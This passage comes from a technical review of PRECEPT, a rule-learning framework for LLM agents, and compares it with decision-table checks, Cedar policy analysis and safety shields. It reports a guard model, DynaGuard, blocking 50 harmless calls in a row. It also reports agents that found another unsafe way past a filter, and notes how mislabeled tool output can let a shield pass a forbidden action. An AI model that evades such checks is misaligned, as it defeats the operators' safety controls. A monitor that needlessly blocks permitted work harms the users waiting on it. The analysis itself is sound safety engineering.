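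In software integration, PRECEPT's interval for two conditions runs from about 8% to 75%, which is too wide to tell a poor method from a good one. Shahmansoori attributes the lower scores to the difficulty of the domain. One possible reason is that the agent had not found the right service for some single conditions. If so, the proof's assumption that the set of rules is complete would not hold.

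Part of PRECEPT's lead may also come from the list of tiers, which is in PRECEPT's own server code. If Reflexion and ExpeL did not receive the list, they had to guess that safety comes before speed. A fairer test would add one sentence about the ranking to their prompts. Training the agents on orders with several conditions would also be useful, because a real shipment always has a destination and a delivery speed as well as any hazard.

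### Checking a rule set for gaps and conflicts

PRECEPT checks for conflicts between single-condition rules when it retrieves them for an order. Engineers can often find such conflicts before the first order arrives by checking the rules as a set for completeness and consistency. A rule set is *complete* if every possible case matches at least one rule, and *consistent* if no case matches rules that require different actions.

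An exact-lookup table is consistent automatically because each key has only one row, but it is rarely complete. Broader rules, such as "all hazardous goods go to Hamburg", cover many combinations at once and can therefore conflict. If *G*ᵢ stands for the condition of rule *i*, a set of *m* rules is complete if

*G*₁ ∨ *G*₂ ∨ … ∨ *G*ₘ

is true in every possible case, where ∨ means "or". It is consistent if ¬(*G*ᵢ ∧ *G*ⱼ), meaning "not both", is true in every case for each pair of rules with different actions. Logicians call an expression that is always true a *tautology*, and a program can test for one without waiting for real cases.

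Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson applied this idea to the requirements of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. A later experience report, *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, describes the analysis as testing whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies. Its definition of completeness is stricter than the one for tables, because the requirements must specify a response to every sequence of inputs as well as every single input. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a similar technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory for requirements written as tables. The technique finds missing cases, type errors, circular definitions and nondeterminism, meaning that the tables allow different responses to the same situation.

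Business software often uses Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for decision tables whose cells can contain ranges as well as single values. In *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN Decision Tables*, Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2018) treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input. Two rules overlap if their boxes do, and a rule is missing for any inputs that fall outside every box.

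For example, one rule could send hazardous goods of up to 500 kg to Hamburg, and another could send any goods between 200 and 1,000 kg to Ningbo. The rules overlap for hazardous goods between 200 and 500 kg, and neither covers harmless goods under 200 kg or anything above 1,000 kg. Earlier methods first had to split the ranges into non-overlapping pieces, which could make the table grow exponentially with the number of numerical inputs. Calvanese and colleagues avoid this step, so a company wouldn't need to sort weights into a common set of bins before checking its rules. They built the check into an open-source editor and tested it on large tables derived from lending data.

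Some rules overlap intentionally. A DMN table therefore has a *hit policy*, which determines what happens when several rules match. The table in this section uses the definitions in Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* and applies them to 300 kg of hazardous goods.

| Hit policy | Meaning | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only one rule may match | Violation, because both match |
| Any | Several may match if their outputs agree | Violation, because the ports differ |
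| First | The first matching rule in the table wins | Hamburg, if that rule comes first |
| Priority | The output with the highest priority wins | Hamburg, if it ranks above Ningbo |

None of these policies needs a model. The first two expose the conflict so that somebody can correct it, while the other two always produce an answer and can hide a mistake. Drools' *DMN Validation Decision Table Analysis*, a list of planned checks for an open-source rule engine, includes a search for *masked* rules, which never take effect under a priority policy because a higher-priority rule always overrides them.

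The same kind of check could have listed the nine tied pairs in PRECEPT. The company could then have asked a shipping expert for nine more rules, and the agent would not have needed the model for those pairs. Orders with three tied codes might still need separate rules.

### Proving properties of a whole policy

A rule set with no gaps or conflicts can still allow something dangerous. *Policy analysis* tests whether a stated requirement holds for every possible request. AWS designed its access-policy language, Cedar, to support this kind of analysis. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids an action, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and Cedar needs no tie-breaking rule.

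This also solves the problem with Rotterdam. The company could permit bookings in general, forbid hazardous goods at unlicensed ports and forbid the European shipment at ports without an inspection post. Cedar would then reject Hamburg and Antwerp and allow Rotterdam. But Cedar only evaluates requests from another program, so that program would have to propose Rotterdam first. Some agents already use policies like these to check a model's proposed actions.

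A compiler translates the policy into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a case that violates a given requirement. AWS gives the example of checking whether a policy could ever allow someone other than the owner to view a resource. If no violation exists, the requirement holds for every request, including combinations that nobody thought to test. If one exists, the solver's output can be used to build a counterexample, such as a particular user and file.

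*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) covers five such analyses. They check whether a policy denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies never allow the same request. Comparing the old and new versions of a policy can show that an update allows no new requests.

The compiler could contain errors, so Torlak used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the analyses are sound and complete. *Soundness* means that if the analysis reports that a requirement holds, it does hold. *Completeness*, used here in a different sense than for decision tables, means that every reported violation comes with a genuine counterexample. Both properties depend on the solver being correct and on requests having the declared form. Zelkova, AWS's older tool for its access policies, is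 sound but not complete, so it may raise false alarms.

Torlak reports that establishing these guarantees took 158 hours for the framework's models and 505 for its proofs, but adding the five analyses then took only one working day. In eight example applications with two to 15 policies each, the solver typically needed less than 40 milliseconds per question, and the largest application took seven seconds for 448 questions. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight, namely redundant policies and policies that unintentionally made others irrelevant. At this speed, an agent that learns rules could have each new one checked before using it, although far larger rule sets would require many more questions.

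Even a correct forbid rule can fail to block a request. Torlak uses a definition in which a rule applies only if it evaluates to true. If a calculation in the rule causes an error, for instance because a number is too large, the rule does not apply and another rule may permit the request. Cedar's formal specification therefore includes a separate analysis to prove that a policy never causes an error on well-formed input.

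The methods differ in what they can establish before deployment.

| Method | What it can establish in advance |
|---|---|
| Exact lookup table | Which action each stored key leads to |
| PRECEPT's tiers | Which rule wins when one has the highest tier |
| Checked decision table | That every case has a rule and that no rules conflict |
| Analysed Cedar policy | That no possible request can violate a stated requirement |

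Checking a lookup table row by row covers only the stored keys, not the answers the model gives when no row matches. A Cedar policy also covers those answers if every booking has to pass through it.

None of this shows that the rules are the right ones. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, preserved the meaning of the requirements and kept the agent useful all at once. People who know the requirements can help if they are shown in plain terms what the rules do. *ControlsDSL* (2026) describes a language for compliance checks that generates a readable scenario for every path through a rule, with a proof that the scenarios cover every well-typed input. Its evaluation used 397 checks that AWS runs in production. A port official could read such scenarios and notice that the system applies the rule for ordinary goods to lithium batteries.

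## Blocking actions that have already failed

A PRECEPT agent has to guess when it has no rule for an order or when its rule turns out to be wrong. Shahmansoori adds a filter that stops the agent from making the same wrong guess twice, and lists this "provable pruning" (removing options before the agent acts) among the framework's advantages. The proof is correct, but it covers only failures that have already happened.

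### The forbidden set

If the agent tries to book Ningbo for the hazardous-goods order and the booking tool returns an error, the program first sorts the error into one of three classes.

| Class | Examples | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (physically or logically impossible) | Port closure, strike | The program blocks the option |
| Soft (a programmer decides whether retries are allowed) | Busy service, congestion | The program blocks the option |
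| Transient (a passing fault) | Timeout | The agent may try again |

If the error is hard or soft, the program adds Ningbo to the *forbidden set* for that condition key. The model can propose any port on the next attempt, but before carrying out the proposal, the program rejects any port that is in the forbidden set or missing from the list of valid options. If necessary, it picks a port the agent has not tried. The set is a hash table, like the rule store. The program also saves failed options to a file and loads them when it next starts, so they can stay forbidden for later orders.

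### What Theorem B.7 proves

Theorem B.7 states that if the program has recorded the failure of option *f* at step *t*, then

P(the agent tries *f* again at step *t*′) = 0 for every *t*′ > *t*.

The program checks every proposal against the forbidden set before executing it. This check never misses an entry, and the program rejects every proposal that is in the set, so the probability of executing a forbidden action is zero whatever the model proposes.

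The theorem holds only under two settings, both of which are PRECEPT's defaults. Random fallback must be off, because otherwise the agent picks an option at random once it has exhausted the list, possibly a forbidden one. The setting that allows retries after soft errors must also be off.

Blocking a failed action also assumes that each action has only one name. If the list of options contains both "Ningbo" and "Port of Ningbo", a ban on one leaves the other available. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking agents' tool calls that ignores capital letters and surrounding spaces when it compares names, which would catch "ningbo" but not "Port of Ningbo". Actions with numerical arguments are even harder to block, because an agent barred from booking 500 kg to Ningbo could try 499 kg, then 498. PRECEPT's benchmark avoids this by offering a fixed list of ports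 or services.

The set contains only recorded failures, which exclude timeouts, so the agent could use all its attempts on a port whose booking system keeps timing out. It might also book twice, since a timeout does not show that the first booking failed.

The theorem also implies that the search ends. If every failure removes one option from a finite list, the agent eventually finds the right option or runs out of options, in which case it can pass the order to a person.

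In a corollary, Shahmansoori puts the expected number of wasted retries at zero for PRECEPT and at |*F*| · *p* · *R* for verbal memory, where |*F*| is the number of failed options, *p* the probability that the model forgets to exclude a bad option, and *R* the number of retries left. The formula for verbal memory cannot be right in general. With three failed ports, a 50% chance of forgetting and two retries left, it gives 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 wasted retries, which is more than the agent has. An intermediate step in the proof divides by the number of options, but the final formula omits this division.

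### How many failures the block saves

A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate of how many failures the block prevents. Suppose one of *n* options is right and the agent guesses at random. If it never repeats a guess, the right option is equally likely to come in any position, so the agent fails between 0 and *n* − 1 times before finding it, or (*n* − 1)/2 times on average. If it can repeat guesses, each one succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so it needs *n* attempts on average, of which *n* − 1 fail.

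| Options | Average failures without repeats | Average failures with repeats | Success within four attempts, without and with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (shipping) | 1.5 | 3 | 100% / 68.4% |
| 15 (software integration) | 7 | 14 | 26.7% / 24.1% |
| 20 (travel booking) | 9.5 | 19 | 20.0% / 18.5% |

Preventing an agent from repeating failed actions halves its average number of failures. If the agent has only a few attempts, however, this helps much more with four options than with 15, because random guesses rarely repeat when there are many options.

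Blocking failed actions can help a language model more than it would help a random guesser, because the model may keep repeating the same wrong choice. Reflexion chose "salesforce" on all five attempts at some tasks and would probably have kept choosing it. A forbidden set would have forced it to choose another service on the second attempt, although 13 of the 14 remaining services were also wrong.

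Blocking failed actions does not prevent the first failure. A wrong port usually means delay and expense for a shipping company, but in a safety-critical use the first failure may be an accident. Suppose one in 100 failed bookings of hazardous goods causes an accident, and the company receives orders with 1,000 new condition keys. If the agent guessed at random among four ports, it would cause about 30 accidents without the block and 15 with it.

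The forbidden set can't prevent the same mistake in a slightly different case, because in the proof each condition key has its own set. With 20 possible conditions and five in each key, 3,876 keys contain HAZMAT. If Ningbo refuses all hazardous goods, it could fail once for each of those keys. A single set for all keys would prevent the repeated failures, but it would also ban Ningbo for harmless goods.

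PRECEPT can sometimes detect an obstacle without failing first, by sending diagnostic queries to the environment and adding any constraints it finds to the forbidden set. This works only if someone has written a query for that danger, and none of the nine experiments isolates the effect of these queries.

### When the block is wrong

PRECEPT classes port closures and strikes as hard errors, even though both end. The theorem holds for every later step, so it doesn't allow a ban to expire. If the agent bans Hamburg during a two-day strike, it can't go back there afterwards unless something outside the theorem lifts the ban.

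The program can also misclassify a passing fault as a lasting one. Suppose the right port briefly fails in 2% of bookings, and the program wrongly classes one in ten of these faults as hard or soft. Each booking then has a 0.2% chance of banning the right port. After 500 orders with the same key, the chance that the right port has been banned is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Permanent bans therefore become riskier the longer the agent runs.

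The company could ban an option only after two failures in a row, which would make wrongful bans very rare if the faults are independent. But the agent would then try every wrong port twice, and with four ports the average number of failures would rise from 1.5 to 3, the same as for random guessing with repeats. Alternatively, the company could let bans expire after a week and accept an occasional repeated failure. Either change would give up Theorem B.7's guarantee of zero repeated failures, but for bookings that would often be worthwhile.

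Something like this may have happened in PRECEPT's Experiment 7. Shahmansoori trained the agents, changed the right answers and let the agents retry up to three times. The first attempt doesn't appear to count as a retry, since Reflexion made five attempts in Experiment 1, where the limit was four retries. The shipping agent therefore had four attempts for four ports, and should have solved every order if it never repeated a failure and never blocked the right port. It solved 72.7% at the first encounter after the change (95% confidence interval ± 18.4 percentage points). Random guessing with no memory would have solved 68.4%.

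Shahmansoori does not explain this gap. One possible cause is that bans carried over from training. If the agent had tried Ningbo before it found Hamburg, it may have saved a ban on Ningbo, which may have been the right answer after the change. An agent that searched in random order during training would have banned half of the wrong ports on average. If all these bans had carried over, it would have found the new answer only about half the time. The actual result lies between this and 100%, so perhaps only some of the bans persisted. This explanation also fits Experiment 5, where the agent eventually solved every shipping order with the same number of retries. The answers stayed the same in that experiment, so old bans would have done no harm.

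The later encounters fit this explanation less well. Eventual success rose to 76.7%, 92.2% and then 100%, although the last figure comes from only eight runs. A permanent ban on the right port would have made those orders unsolvable every time, so either something lifted the bans or they were not the cause. Another possible cause is a default setting that stops the agent as soon as the model reports that no options are left. If the model reported this too early, some ports would have been left untried. A log of every ban and attempt could help determine which explanation is right.

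Some blocks are wrong from the start. Anand and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent's tool calls comply with a set of rules. An agent running on Gemma 4, a small open model, had to book an economy flight. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, on the grounds that the agent first had to ask the user for confirmation, which the manual required only for certain tasks. DynaGuard also had no record of the calls it had already blocked, so it kept returning the same explanation and the agent kept trying the same three calls.

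Even a correct block may not help the agent finish its task. In another test by Anand and colleagues, a user asked for a business-class seat that the travel rules did not allow. A system with fixed rules blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and five runs ended without any flight. Dantas and colleagues review a study of customer-service agents in which a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely. They often found another unsafe way to do the same thing. Nobody has replicated this study, and other agents may do much better. PRECEPT is less likely to stall than the agents in these tests because it switches to an untried option, but it cannot check whether that option is safe.

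### Blocking before the first failure

A *shield* is a program that blocks dangerous actions before any has failed. Engineers compute it from a written safety requirement and a model of how the world can respond to each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise have to try unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe.

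One of their examples is a controller that learns to fill a hot-water tank using as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The model of the world consists of limits on the flow: between 1 and 2 litres per second in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second out. The engineers don't need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that doesn't affect safety.

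To compute the shield, a program treats the problem as a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which can set any flow within the limits. The program starts from the states in which the tank has overflowed or run dry and works backwards, marking every state from which the environment could force one of these failures. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can always keep the tank safe. The shield allows an action only if the next state will be in this region whatever the environment does.

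The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds at 2 litres per second would fill the tank to 100. A forbidden set would allow the tank to overflow at least once, and would then probably block the wrong action. The last action before the overflow was to leave the valve open, which the wear rule required by then, but the mistake was opening it a few seconds earlier.

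Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent cannot violate the requirement during or after training, as long as the environment fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice when it is unsafe.

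If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a change in water pressure raises the inflow to 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and over the next three seconds 9 more litres flow in and the tank overflows. Engineers can guard against this by choosing wider limits in the model, which must cover everything that can happen but may also include things that never do. However, wider limits make the shield stricter and may leave the agent with no safe action. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that no shield can then be computed, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

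A drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically. Engineers can then use a *probabilistic shield*, which allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk of an accident below a limit over a certain number of steps. The total risk can still exceed that limit, because the shield recalculates the risk at each step without counting the risk already taken. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and a shortcut carries a 6% risk each time. The shield allows the shortcut at every step, because taking it once stays within the limit. An agent that takes it four times has a 21.9% chance of an accident. Stricter versions count past risks, but they are harder to compute and block more actions.

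Model size is another obstacle. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Engineers reduce the number of states by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

### Shields for LLM agents

An LLM agent follows written instructions, so someone has to turn them into a formal requirement. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to translate company manuals into temporal logic. In their example, one rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance, and another forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. A program converts the rules into a game between the agent and its tools, similar to the one for the water tank. If the agent proposes a forbidden call, the shield blocks it and suggests an allowed one. The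 shield also prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls.

The researchers measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five runs. The table shows some of the results for the version that gives advice as text.

| Agent and tasks | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), banking | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B), banking | 82% | 90% |
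| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% | 26% |

The gains are large for weak agents, but a system that guaranteed success would have reached 100%. Some of the remaining failures may be unfinished tasks rather than broken rules, and others may come from the translation, which the researchers tested on examples but did not prove correct. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that enforces such rules while the model is still writing its action, and reports 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks. However, conformance is only as good as the rules, and an agent that follows them all could still do something dangerous that no rule covers.

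The model of the world is also less certain here than for a water tank. Tools often answer in ordinary text, so Anand and colleagues use a second language model to assign each answer one of a few fixed labels, such as "at least 500 km". The shield then makes a deterministic decision based on a label that was produced stochastically. If the second model labels a 400 km route "at least 500 km", the shield will allow a flight that the manual forbids.

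For the shipping company, a shield would need a complete list of the ports licensed for each hazardous substance, a correct description of the cargo, and a booking tool that works as documented. A Cedar policy needs much the same information to reject a single unlicensed booking. A shield can also block actions that could lead to a violation later. If a ship's route has only one licensed port left and that port could close, the shield can block the loading of the cargo before the ship sails.

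The company could still use a forbidden set for the choices the shield allows. If only two of the four ports are licensed, the agent searches between those two, and the expected number of failures per new key falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If the list of licences is correct, each failure is a rejected booking at a port that could have handled the goods safely.

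## Learning rules and replacing them when conditions change

Exact lookup gives the same answer for the same key only while the table stays the same. A PRECEPT agent changes its table as it works, so it may send an order to Hamburg in March and an identical order to Rotterdam in April, either because it has learned something or because it has stored a mistake.

### How a rule enters and leaves the table

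When an attempt succeeds, the program stores the order's condition key with the action that worked. PRECEPT gives the new rule the maximum confidence, 1.0, after this single success, which is a lot of trust to place in one observation. An engineer would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a rule fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

The stored action is also only the first one that worked. If Hamburg and Rotterdam both accept the goods but Hamburg costs twice as much, an agent that tried Hamburg first will keep booking it because those bookings never fail.

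When a stored rule fails, the program halves the rule's confidence and adds one to its failure count. After two failures in a row, it deletes the rule. A success resets the count to zero and raises the confidence by 0.25, up to the maximum. The published algorithm uses only the failure count to decide when to delete a rule.

Waiting for a second failure protects good rules from passing faults. If a rule fails with probability *f* at each use, independently of earlier uses, it lasts on average

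(1 + *f*) / *f*²

uses before two failures occur in a row. That is 2,550 uses for a rule that fails 2% of the time and two for a rule that always fails. The threshold works less well for rules in between. A rule that is wrong for one order in ten, perhaps because the key leaves out a condition that matters, lasts 110 uses on average and causes 11 failures before the program deletes it.

Shahmansoori attributes the wrong shipping rules in Experiment 5 to *race conditions* during parallel training. In a race condition, the result depends on which process finishes first, so two training runs on the same orders can produce different tables.

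### Experiment 4: learning from repeated orders

Experiment 4 tested how quickly the agents learned as they worked. They saw each key once in training and then four more times, with up to two retries per order in shipping and four in software integration. Shahmansoori used ten seeds for shipping and nine for integration. Each cell gives first-try success for PRECEPT, Reflexion and ExpeL, in that order.

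| Encounter | Shipping | Software integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% / 38.8% / 36.6% | 30.3% / 16.8% / 18.5% |
| 2 | 82.5% / 62.5% / 65.0% | 51.4% / 17.7% / 21.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% / 60.0% / 72.5% | 63.5% / 23.5% / 27.2% |
| 4 | 100.0% / 67.5% / 85.0% | 70.4% / 26.9% / 30.6% |

By the fourth encounter, PRECEPT was significantly ahead of Reflexion and ExpeL in both domains. In the integration domain, neither Reflexion nor ExpeL improved significantly.

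Simple search accounts for PRECEPT's improvement in first-try accuracy in shipping between the first and second encounters. At the first encounter, the agent's first choice of port was right for 44.8% of orders and wrong for 55.2%. When it was wrong, two retries among the three remaining ports should find the right one two times out of three. If the agent stores every correct port it finds, its first choice at the second encounter should be right in 44.8% + 55.2% × 2/3 = 81.6% of cases. The measured figure was 82.5%.

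The scores at the first encounter are surprisingly low compared with Experiment 3, where PRECEPT solved 77.5% of shipping orders and 63.3% of integration tasks on the first try after the same single training encounter per key. Fewer retries may explain part of the difference in shipping, but the integration agent had the same number of retries in both experiments. The evidence for PRECEPT's speed of learning is therefore stronger than the evidence for its absolute scores.

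### When documents contradict experience

A PRECEPT agent can also use documents the company supplies before deployment, such as a port guide. Suppose the guide recommends Ningbo for an order, but the agent's own bookings point to Hamburg. PRECEPT checks for such contradictions with six methods, including a text classifier and, optionally, a language model's vote. It can then choose between the two sources based on the age of the document, the amount of evidence, or other criteria. By default, it uses *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing between options whose reliability is uncertain.

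The program models the reliability of each source as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α / (α + β). Documents start at Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.5, and experience starts at Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.625. When the sources conflict, the program draws one random number from each distribution and follows the source with the higher number. It then adds 1 to that source's α and 1 to the other source's β.

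With these starting values, the guide would win about 29% of the draws, ignoring the confidence weights that PRECEPT also applies. The randomness lets PRECEPT occasionally test the source that looks worse. But the agent can book different ports in two runs with the same order and table, unless the company fixes the seed.

In Experiment 6, Shahmansoori gave the agents documents that recommended a real but wrong option for every key. The table shows PRECEPT's results.

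| | Without false documents | With false documents |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping, first try | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Shipping, eventually | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Software integration, first try | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Software integration, eventually | 88.3% | 81.7% |

The false documents did little harm, but the experiment was too small to measure the effect precisely. The other agents' results changed by at most five percentage points in either direction. In shipping, with four keys and ten seeds, five points is two orders.

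Shahmansoori presents the results as confirmation of the Thompson sampling model. Between 73 and 472 conflicts arose in each of the 20 runs with false documents, and experience won all of them. If random draws had settled the conflicts from the beginning, the chance of the documents losing even the first draw in all 20 runs would have been 0.714²⁰, or about 0.1%. One of the other criteria, such as the amount of evidence, probably settled at least the early conflicts.

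The final reliability scores are also less informative than they look, because they only count how often each source lost. A source that starts at Beta(5, 5) and loses *n* conflicts ends with a mean of 5 / (10 + *n*), which is 6% for 73 conflicts and 1% for 472. This is exactly the range in the paper. The documents in this experiment were always wrong, so losing a conflict was equivalent to being wrong.

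In real use they could differ. If the port authority corrected its guide after 73 lost conflicts, the new edition would have almost no chance of winning a draw, even if every entry were now right. A warning that contradicts a series of lucky bookings would also lose. The company could start each new edition with a fresh record and keep safety warnings out of the draw.

### Experiment 7: after the right answers change

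*Drift* is a change in the world that makes a stored rule wrong. In Experiment 7, the right answers changed after training. The agents saw each key three times before the change and four times after it. The table shows the results for shipping. The last row covers eight runs instead of ten because an external service failed.

| Encounter after the change | PRECEPT, first try | PRECEPT, eventually | Reflexion, first try | ExpeL, first try |
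|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% | 72.7% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 76.7% | 43.7% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 92.2% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 100.0% | 43.8% | 77.1% |

At the first encounter, PRECEPT scored below both other agents, as expected of a program that automatically applies outdated rules. But the 95% confidence intervals of about 17 to 24 percentage points overlap widely, so the order of the three agents could be due to chance.

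By the fourth encounter, PRECEPT had gained 55 percentage points. The abstract reports this gain with a *p*-value of 0.031, but that value is for PRECEPT's lead over Reflexion at the fourth encounter. PRECEPT's lead over ExpeL was only six points, with intervals of about 30 points on either side. ExpeL also eventually solved more orders than PRECEPT at each of the first three encounters.

PRECEPT's first-try success rate at each encounter is close to its eventual success rate at the previous one. It eventually solved 72.7% of orders at the first encounter and solved 72.7% on the first try at the second. The corresponding rates were 76.7% and 75.8% for the second and third encounters, and 92.2% and 83.3% for the third and fourth. In software integration, the three pairs were 37.5% and 37.5%, 48.7% and 48.7%, and 58.2% and 60.7%.

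This pattern suggests that a successful retry overwrites the old rule immediately. If the old rule had stayed until its second failure, the shipping agent would have used it again at the second encounter, and its first-try success would have remained near 28%. Deletion probably matters mainly for orders where every retry fails, because no new rule then replaces the old one.

The other agents often failed to reproduce answers they had already found. ExpeL eventually solved 75.7% of shipping orders when it first encountered them, but it solved only 53.3% on the first try when it encountered them again. For Reflexion, the figures were 68.3% and 43.7%. This is good evidence for storing solutions in a table, and it doesn't depend on the number of conditions or on the theory of partial matches.

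Immediate overwriting bypasses the protection that the two-failure threshold was meant to give. Suppose Hamburg is the cheapest port but rejects one booking because of a brief fault. The agent retries with Rotterdam, succeeds, and stores Rotterdam as the new rule. It then keeps using the more expensive port, and nothing prompts it to try Hamburg again.

It is also unclear how many answers changed. Shahmansoori reports that more than 93% did. If so, an agent that still applied its old rules should have been right on the first try in at most 7% of integration tasks, but PRECEPT was right in 37.5% (± 16.6 points). The results fit better if the new answers were chosen at random, which would leave about half of them unchanged with two services to choose from and about a quarter with four ports. In that case, the agent had far fewer outdated rules to replace than the paper states, and it would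 have done worse if every answer had changed.

### Checking the drift theorem

Shahmansoori also offers a theorem about how reliably an agent gets rid of an outdated rule. If it notices each failure with probability *d* and the deletion threshold is θ, the theorem puts the probability that the rule survives θ encounters at no more than

(1 − *d*)^θ.

The PRECEPT paper assumes *d* = 0.95 for PRECEPT and 0.60 for verbal memory. With a threshold of two, the rule survives in 0.25% of cases for PRECEPT and 16% for verbal memory. The paper's claim of 64 times better "drift resilience" is the ratio of these two rates.

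The formula (1 − *d*)² is wrong for PRECEPT's algorithm, which deletes a rule only after recording two failures. The rule survives two failures if the agent misses at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − *d*². The original formula gives the probability of missing both, so it describes an agent that deletes a rule after the first failure it notices.

| | Theorem | Published algorithm |
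|---|---|---|
| PRECEPT (*d* = 0.95) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Verbal memory (*d* = 0.60) | 16% | 64% |
| Ratio | 64 | 6.6 |

The theorem also implies, implausibly, that an agent can remove bad rules more reliably by waiting for more failures. With a threshold of five failures, it gives a bad rule a survival probability of about 0.00003%, whereas by the same reasoning as above, the algorithm would keep the rule in 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of cases.

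Even a factor of 6.6 overstates the practical difference. If a missed failure counts as a success and resets the count, an outdated rule lasts (1 + *d*) / *d*² encounters on average, which is 2.2 for PRECEPT and 4.4 for verbal memory. PRECEPT would drop an outdated rule about twice as fast. However, the two values of *d* are assumptions, and verbal memory has no failure count to apply a threshold to.

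### Changes that nobody reports

The theorem assumes that the agent can detect nearly every failure. A booking tool returns an error if a port is closed, but it may accept a booking that leads to a two-week delay at customs. The agent then records a success and keeps the rule. For delays like this, the theorem's *d* is close to zero.

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) examines changes that the environment does not signal. An agent that only answers questions from an outdated memory gives a wrong answer, but one that acts on it can send a payment to the wrong recipient or delete files. The paper argues that an agent can tell whether a memory is still valid only by checking the live environment when it retrieves the memory. Since checks take time and money, the agent has to choose whether to trust the memory, verify it or solve the task again.

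For the shipping company, a check is worthwhile if the probability that the rule is outdated, multiplied by the cost of a wrong booking, exceeds the cost of the check. If a status query costs €5 and a wrong booking costs €2,000, the company should check whenever that probability is above 0.25%. A query can't rule out the port closing after the ship has left.

Sometimes the agent receives relevant news but doesn't connect it with what it has stored. For example, a message that a carrier now loads its hazardous cargo in Bremerhaven makes the Hamburg rule for that carrier obsolete, even though the message doesn't mention Hamburg. *STALE* (2026) calls this an implicit conflict and presents 400 such scenarios to test whether an agent notices that the old information is outdated, rejects questions that assume it is still true, and acts on the new information without a reminder.

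Failure counts don't help here, because nothing has failed yet. Similarity search doesn't help much either, because an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a question (*PACMI*, 2026), so the search will still find it. The system in that paper records which memories depend on which evidence. When new evidence invalidates one memory, the system passes the change on to the memories that depend on it.

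PRECEPT handles part of this problem. It rebuilds the agent's prompt from the current table, so a deleted rule also disappears from the prompt. But a successful recovery can also produce a stored procedure and single-condition rules, which the published deletion routine doesn't remove.

*PACMI* also keeps outdated memories as historical records, whereas PRECEPT removes them. This matters when a change is later reversed. When a strike in Hamburg ends, a company that kept the old rule can restore it, but a PRECEPT agent has to learn again that Hamburg works. Experiment 7 tested only one abrupt change, and Shahmansoori leaves gradual and recurring changes to future work.

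### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The best-known example of how much work a large rule base creates is XCON, originally called R1, an expert system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It worked out which components a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. An early version had 772 rules, and by some estimates the system grew to 6,000. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback after deployment in 1981 was the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid. DEC estimated that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed every year.

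If the rules changed at the same rate as the product knowledge, DEC's staff had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, or about ten to twelve every working day. DEC later developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to change.

Changing one of XCON's rules could affect when others applied, because the rules worked on a shared description of the order. An exact-lookup table avoids this difficulty, since changing a row affects only the cases with that key.

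The same independence means that a general change requires many separate corrections. Of the possible keys in the earlier example, 3,876 contain HAZMAT. If a quarter of them point to Ningbo and Ningbo stops accepting hazardous goods, 969 rows become wrong on the same day. A PRECEPT agent would discover them one failed booking at a time. An employee who reads the announcement could find every row containing both HAZMAT and Ningbo and disable them all within minutes. This would be much harder with verbal notes, and it may be the most useful consequence of storing rules explicitly.

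### Calculating rules from a log

PRECEPT's table depends on the order of events, because each success can overwrite the result of an earlier one. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* describes a system for robots that instead keeps every event in a log and calculates the rules from it.

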